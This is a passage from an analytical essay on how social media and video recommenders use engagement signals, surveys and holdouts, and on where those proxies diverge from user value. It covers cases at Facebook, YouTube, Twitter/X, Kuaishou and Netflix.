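| Engagement and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
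| Plus "likely to return for posts like this" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning helped. The "worth your time" question added nothing, although it is the closest of the three to user value. Perhaps the engagement data already contained any information it could add, or the worth of one video has too little effect on whether somebody opens an app. But people may also return to an app whether or not they think it deserves their time. The woman who regrets her late-night cookery clips, for example, could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. In that case, even a perfect forecast of retention would miss the value gap.

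The short time horizon is another limitation. Bakhshi and colleagues say that next-day forecasts and a 14-day live test do not establish effects on longer-run user value. Forecasting months ahead requires past experiments that ran for months, which brings back the drawbacks of a holdout.

### When the check joins the reward

Once a platform has a survey model that predicts satisfaction better than watch time does, the obvious next step is to rank by it. Meta, Kuaishou and YouTube have all done so in some form, and their results look good.

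Meta boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues gave questionnaire answers their own small part of the ranking network, so that the far more plentiful behavioural data would not outweigh them, and trained the main ranking to agree with it. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic in two feeds, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%. The number of videos viewed also rose, avoiding the fall that Kuaishou had treated as a warning sign in OneRec.

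The higher ratings come from real users, so they show that the survey models can find videos people rate well. They are not independent evidence that people are better off, because each ranking was trained on the same question that measured its success. The other outcomes are more informative, such as the 0.34% fall in violations of Meta's content rules, which Meta does not describe as a target of the survey model.

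YouTube holds back some survey answers from training so that it can test its survey model's predictions against them. This guards against gaps between predicted and actual answers, but it doesn't help if the survey question is a flawed measure of value, because the held-back answers come from the same question.

Limiting how strongly a ranker optimises for a survey score helps to preserve the score's meaning. Bakhshi and colleagues add a fixed boost when the predicted chance of a positive answer exceeds 0.76, the threshold at which 80% of predicted positives were correct. A video predicted at 0.99 gets the same boost as one at 0.77, so the boost does not favour extreme predictions. Videos between 0.38 and 0.76 keep their ordinary score. The live gains were correspondingly modest. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and "not interested" presses fell by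 2.6%.

Kuaishou replaced one signal with another in its push notifications. In *HGenPush*, a system described in July 2026, a generative model picks the video that a notification advertises. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, because a click shows initial interest but not whether the content was any good. They do not measure how much clickbait there was.

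They first tried giving more weight to clicks that led to long viewing. This damaged the model badly, cutting the share of cases where its top 100 candidates included the right video from 39.6% to 33.9%. They then rebuilt the reward from what people did after clicking. Each video in the session earns points for every condition it meets:

| What the user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Watched for long enough to count as a valid play, opened the author's profile, or stayed in the comments | +2 each |
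| Liked, followed, shared or commented | +1 each |
| Left after a short play | −2 |
| Pressed dislike | −5 |
| Reported the video | −10 |

Training compares the videos within a session, as OneRec does within a group. If someone taps a notification, abandons the first video at once, watches and likes a second, and watches a third, the scores are −2, 3 and 2, and the advantages are −1.4, +0.9 and +0.5. The model becomes less likely to generate the abandoned video and more likely to generate the other two. The share of cases with the right video in the top 100 stayed at 39.4%.

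In a live comparison with the click-only version, completed plays rose by 0.9%, likes by 0.75% and shares by 7.6%. The increase in daily active users over the old production system grew from 0.126% to 0.153%. The gains in plays, likes and shares show that the model learned its new reward. Before the change, these measures could have served as a check on the clicks, but they are now part of the reward and can't serve as an independent check. Daily active users are not part of the reward, but they only measure whether notifications bring people back, so they can't show whether people are glad to be interrupted.

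The new reward also has weaknesses that an optimiser could exploit. A video that starts a quarrel can earn 5 points (2 for the play, 2 for time spent in the comments and 1 for a comment), while a useful clip watched quietly to the end earns 2. People who ignore the notifications, or turn them off in irritation, never start a session and so contribute no reward. Liang and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the model has begun to exploit these weaknesses. The measures most likely to reveal this, such as surveys or the rate at which people disable notifications, are not part of the reward.

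A measure kept out of the ranking formula can still be optimised by selection. If a team tests twenty rankings and launches the one with the best survey score, that score tends to overstate the ranking's true performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. A check stays useful for longer if engineers use it to veto launches and rarely to choose between candidates, and if the platform occasionally asks users a new question that no model has learned to predict.

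| Check | What it can detect | How soon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slots | Prediction gaps on single items, including those the ranking avoids | Days to weeks | Worse recommendations in those slots, and little data on the highest predictions |
| Long-running holdout | Slow changes in use, and changes in well-being if they are large enough | Months to years | Some users miss improvements, and engineers maintain an old ranking |
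| Survey | Value gaps on single videos, as far as people can judge and report them | Days to weeks | Interruptions for users, and very few answers |
| Forecast from early signals | A likely change in retention | About two weeks, once fitted to past data | Long past experiments to fit it, and a risk of the wrong sign for new kinds of ranking |

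## What is documented on large social feeds

Companies rarely publish the surveys and holdouts they run on large social feeds, so outsiders rely mainly on leaked memos, published code, a few audits and the experiments companies chose to release. A memo may record that posts in a feed became angrier, but it seldom includes the comparison of predicted and actual reactions needed to tell whether the model mispredicted reactions or the reactions were a poor measure of what users value.

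Each case therefore needs to be sorted by cause, and some have more than one. The signal may have tracked value until the optimiser pushed it to extremes, it may have been a poor guide to value even on ordinary posts, or creators may have learned to game it.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on. Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* why they ranked by expected watch time instead. Ranking by click rate often promoted deceptive videos that viewers did not finish, and they considered watch time a better measure of engagement.

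The expected watch time from showing a video once is the chance of a click multiplied by the average viewing time after a click. Suppose 4% of the people who see an honest title click and watch for five minutes, while 10% of those who see a misleading title click and leave after 20 seconds. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video ahead. Ranking by expected watch time puts the honest video ahead, with 12 seconds per showing compared with 2 seconds for the misleading one.

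As in the clickbait case described earlier, clicks were a poor sign of value even on ordinary items, so the failure was not extremal. Creators made the problem worse. According to *Clickbait Detection in YouTube Videos* (2021), many of them choose titles and thumbnails that don't match the content to get more views and revenue.

That observation dates from years after the switch, and the formula suggests why clickbait survived it. A video gets watch time only if people click on it, so an exaggerated title can still raise its expected watch time. If the honest video's creator oversells it, and clicks double from 4% to 8% while average viewing falls from five minutes to three, expected watch time rises from 12 seconds to 14.4. Optimising for watch time removes the reward for misleading titles when viewers leave at once, but not when they keep watching for a few minutes.

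The evidence in this case is an engineering rationale. Covington and colleagues did not test whether viewers were happier with the new ranking, and they claimed only that watch time was a better measure of engagement, not that it measured a video's worth.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less, and the company did not know why. In January 2018 it reorganised its News Feed around a measure called *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), which gave points to each kind of interaction. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points at launch, based on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed.

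| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the same leak, gives 30 points for an event reply but otherwise gives the same scale.

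Facebook chose the weights in little over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual to estimate how many more posts their authors would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected partly what people found meaningful and partly what made them post more, and the company was worried about how much people were posting.

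The survey found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the published points gave more weight to the type. The type could change the score thirtyfold, whereas the known multipliers for closeness changed it about threefold. A long comment from a stranger earned 9 points, while a close friend's heart emoji earned 5, assuming the friend's interactions kept their full value.

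The change did what Facebook wanted for a while. In tests from August 2018, the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had publicly predicted. Metz cites a later internal note showing that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

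The gains from Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) measure were uneven and did not last. By April 2018 the measure was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits, a change that an A/B test in the first months would have missed.

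Hagey and Horwitz report, without giving figures, that Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Opinions of a feed can fall for reasons unrelated to its ranking. A larger Facebook survey that year found no difference in general well-being between users given a new ranking and a holdout group, so people may have thought less of their feeds without feeling worse.

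### Publishers and parties that adapted

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn to complain that the ranking favoured divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in the outcome, but Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously.

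In a November 2018 comparison of posts linking to BuzzFeed, those with more negative comments got more clicks. The same pattern appeared at 13 other popular publishers. These correlations don't show that anger caused the clicks, but they suggest that clicks would have been a poor check on comments, because posts that started quarrels got more of both.

Political parties described a similar pressure. The social media team of a Polish party estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reasons to blame the algorithm for their attacks. Still, it is unflattering for a team to admit to posting more negative material, and complaints also came from Taiwan and India.

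Creators game the ranking by putting effort into whatever it counts, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues. Facebook's point system gave a comment 30 points whether it was friendly or insulting.

Facebook also arguably used the weights outside the range for which it had evidence. The survey concerned feedback between people who know each other to varying degrees. The researcher Jenna Burrell told Metz that the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook nevertheless used the weights to rank publishers' and politicians' posts, where a comment often comes from somebody who dislikes what they have read. The engagement model had ample data on such posts, so its predictions may have been good, but Facebook had extended the link between a comment and its value to the user to new cases.

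### The angry reaction

Facebook had given extra weight to emoji reactions, including "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced how Facebook reduced this weight.

| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
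| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to press "angry" to show they disliked something, but doing so led Facebook to show them more of it. The reaction was a misleading signal on ordinary posts from the start, even without extreme optimisation.

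Angry reactions were also a small share of the total. According to a 2020 document, users pressed "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have contributed less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. They could still matter a great deal for the few posts that attracted most of them. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post for concentrating on anger when the higher weight had applied to all five new reactions.

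After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while activity on the platform did not change. Nieman Lab (2021) concluded that there had been no trade-off. That conclusion is fair for the last step, from 1.5 likes to zero on a rarely used button, but the finding doesn't show that Facebook could have dropped the original weight of five, or the much larger weight on comments, without reducing activity.

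### Scores without an upper limit

The strongest sign of failure at extreme scores comes from a different part of the system, the demotion of harmful posts. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which would normally push the post far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and halving a score that high would still leave it far above the average.

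A score of one billion is still 500 million after being halved, and Facebook would have had to halve it about 22 times to bring it down to 300. An employee responded, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

The demotion rule worked on the ordinary scores it was designed for but had no effect on the highest ones, so it is a clear case of extremal failure in a safeguard. The scores themselves may or may not have stopped tracking engagement. The heavy-tailed errors described earlier could produce such high scores, but so could a large weight multiplied by many real comments. Merrill and Oremus report no comparison of predicted and actual reactions on these posts.

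Facebook gave live videos a weight of up to 600 in its feed ranking to encourage people to broadcast them, and a company document linked this to the very fast spread of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Short comments such as a single full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted them to push posts up the feed. Facebook stopped counting one-character comments in 2020.

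Another component, called *downstream MSI*, raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Facebook found in early tests that reducing this component for posts about health and civic matters lowered the amount of false content, and it made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg's view was that Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was thus using the proxy to judge a change meant to correct it. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

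Facebook, as Meta was then called, rejected the Journal's account. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, wrote that the articles relied on selective quotations and falsely suggested that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. His reply covers vaccines and teenagers' well-being but does not discuss the ranking weights. Another executive, Lars Backstrom, conceded that people will exploit any optimisation in some way. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the measure three times before launch.

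Clegg's complaint about selection is partly justified, because a whistleblower chose the sample of documents and most of them contain the views of individual employees. But the point values, the dates of the cuts and the lack of a ceiling are facts about the system, and Clegg does not dispute them in his reply.

### Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter published its ranking formula in spring 2023, the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

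*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, values a like at half a repost and a reply at 27 reposts. Either it used an earlier version of the file, which Twitter updated soon after release, or someone confused reposts with likes, since the reply weight of 13.5 is 27 times the like weight of 0.5.

Twitter wrote in its notes on the model that it first set the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve platform metrics. Because replies are much rarer than likes, equal contributions require a larger weight on replies. The initial weights balance the score of an average post, but not that of a post with far more predicted replies than average.

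The table applies the weights to two invented posts, an ordinary photograph of a garden and a remark meant to start an argument.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Garden | Adds | Quarrel | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
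| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.132** | | **1.396** |

The quarrel post scores more than ten times as high as the garden post, although the user is one-fifth as likely to like it, ten times as likely to give it negative feedback and twenty times as likely to report it. Only a large prediction error would reverse the order. If the author still engages with one reply in eight, the quarrel post ranks higher unless its true reply rate is below about 2.5%, less than a third of the predicted rate.

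In this example, the ranking would favour the quarrel even if the model predicted every reaction correctly. Any harm would come from treating an angry reply as a sign of value, a mismatch that is already present on ordinary posts. An extremal failure would require replies to be a good sign of value at the usual rates and a bad one at 8%. That is plausible, because a few replies may come from a conversation and hundreds from a fight, but the formula alone is not enough to tell whether it happens.

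### What Twitter users thought of the result

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* comes closer to measuring the value gap directly. The researchers recruited 806 US adults in February 2023 who used Twitter at least a few times a week, and asked them about both their ranked and their chronological tweets. They collected both sets at the same moment, and the chronological set came only from followed accounts, so the comparison controls for whom people follow.

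The researchers registered 26 outcomes in advance. The table shows some of the differences between the two sets, in standard deviations of the ratings for chronological tweets.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
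| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random ranked tweet was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.06 would correspond to 52%, which is close to chance. For political tweets, the ranked one would score higher on what readers want only 45% of the time.

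Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The ranked feed therefore clearly raised engagement, but it barely raised the value people reported, and it lowered that value for political tweets. Participants rated what Twitter was showing its users at the time, so the finding concerns the engagement signal within its normal operating range.

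The researchers also built a third feed for each participant, made up of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see from the same set of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore reduce hostility overall but make what remains more one-sided. Because each participant had only about twenty tweets to choose from, the results are limited evidence of what a whole platform ranked this way would look like.

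Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated tweets one at a time in a survey rather than while scrolling. The most important limit is that writers may already have learned to post the angry material that the ranking rewarded. That material would then also appear in the chronological feed, and the comparison would understate the ranking's total effect.

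### X's reply predictor in 2026

X announced a new release of its ranking code on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to publish a new release every four weeks. By August the code included working weights again, and a reply now had a weight of 5 while a like still had a weight of 0.5. Counting only the reactions that both formulas share, the garden photograph scores 0.031 under the August weights and the quarrel scores 0.147. The quarrel's lead has shrunk from more than tenfold to less than fivefold, partly because this comparison leaves out the author's engagement with replies.

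In the same month, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies, and wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". He said the company knew that angry replies were leading people to see more such posts, so in July it boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

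Bier's account is the closest a platform has come to confirming the mechanism in the worked example. It also supports classifying the case as a signal that was wrong on ordinary posts, because the replies were real and the predictor learned from them correctly. He gave no data for the reduction and did not define ragebait, so the size of the improvement remains his claim.

The boost in the published code is smaller than the one he described. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it, for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. If the garden photograph comes from such a friend, its score rises from 0.031 to 0.106. The usual discount for accounts the user doesn't follow lowers the score of a stranger's quarrel from 0.147 to 0.110, so the two posts score almost the same.

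But if the friend starts the quarrel, the post's score rises to about 1.35. The boost helps friends' posts that the model expects a user to reply to, including arguments. It works against ragebait to the extent that friends quarrel less than strangers, which is probably true of most people's friends. A user with argumentative friends could get a worse feed. X has changed whose replies count, but the formula still has no term for whether a reply is friendly.

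### Experiments during the 2020 election

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election count against the gloomier reading. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. From two weeks to three months after the start, the ranking had no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, the difference between people's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other.

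*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* reports a companion experiment on the reshares that worried Facebook's staff. Reshares may spread more misinformation and abuse, as the internal memos claimed, but it doesn't follow that removing them changes what people believe within a few months.

These findings are compatible with the audit of Twitter, which asked participants how they felt about the other side straight after reading one tweet, whereas Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes over weeks. An effect of 0.17 standard deviations on momentary feeling could fade within an hour. The experiments by Guess and colleagues still weaken the claim that engagement ranking is a major cause of polarisation in individual users.

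These experiments provide less evidence about user value, because a person can regret an evening of angry posts without changing any political opinion. Like any holdout, they also miss harm caused by creators adapting to the ranking, since both groups saw posts written for the ranked feed.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

The experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* shows that optimising engagement need not narrow what people watch. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran a test on 8.56 million subscribers, keeping some on a frozen version of its recommender for 60 days while the rest received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements included new weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings, and a ranking model that predicts several actions at once.

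| Outcome | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Titles played, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of viewing | −1.2% |

The researchers measured concentration by summing the squares of each title's share of the total, so the figure falls when a few hits lose share to many other titles. The gains went mostly to titles of middling popularity, between the least popular half of the catalogue and the top 5%. The most obscure titles hardly benefited, probably because they generate too little data for even a good model to find their audience.

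The Netflix result is the opposite of the exposure collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, where training on a learned score put fewer different products in first place. Netflix changed its models in small steps, tested each change separately on users and kept measuring real plays. These practices keep a system close to its training range, so the result is better evidence about careful improvement than about optimising hard for a fixed reward.

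The evidence on quality is mixed. Users finished 1.3% more titles, by several definitions of finishing, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the share of played titles that received a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least half an hour. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. They tried to adjust for this but could not establish whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches.

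All the researchers worked for Netflix. The outcomes are behaviours, so the extra hours could still overstate how much viewers valued what they watched. Netflix also differs from a social feed because people pay a subscription, choose from a catalogue of films and series, and don't argue in comments underneath them. Nobody can add a new film overnight because argumentative content did well the day before, so the gaming that publishers described at Facebook is much harder.

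### The verdict against Meta and YouTube and the findings on TikTok

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube, and the European Commission issued findings on TikTok. Both concern how the companies designed their services and whom those designs might harm.

A company can lose such a case whether or not its reward model is accurate. If an app plays the next video automatically and a teenager stays up until three watching, the design may be harmful even if the model predicted every minute of viewing correctly and the logs included thousands of similar teenagers. Showing extremal failure would require evidence that watch time tracked value for users at ordinary levels of use but stopped doing so at the levels the ranking pushed them to. Liability for a harmful design doesn't depend on that comparison, so neither the verdict nor the Commission's findings establish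 extremal failure.
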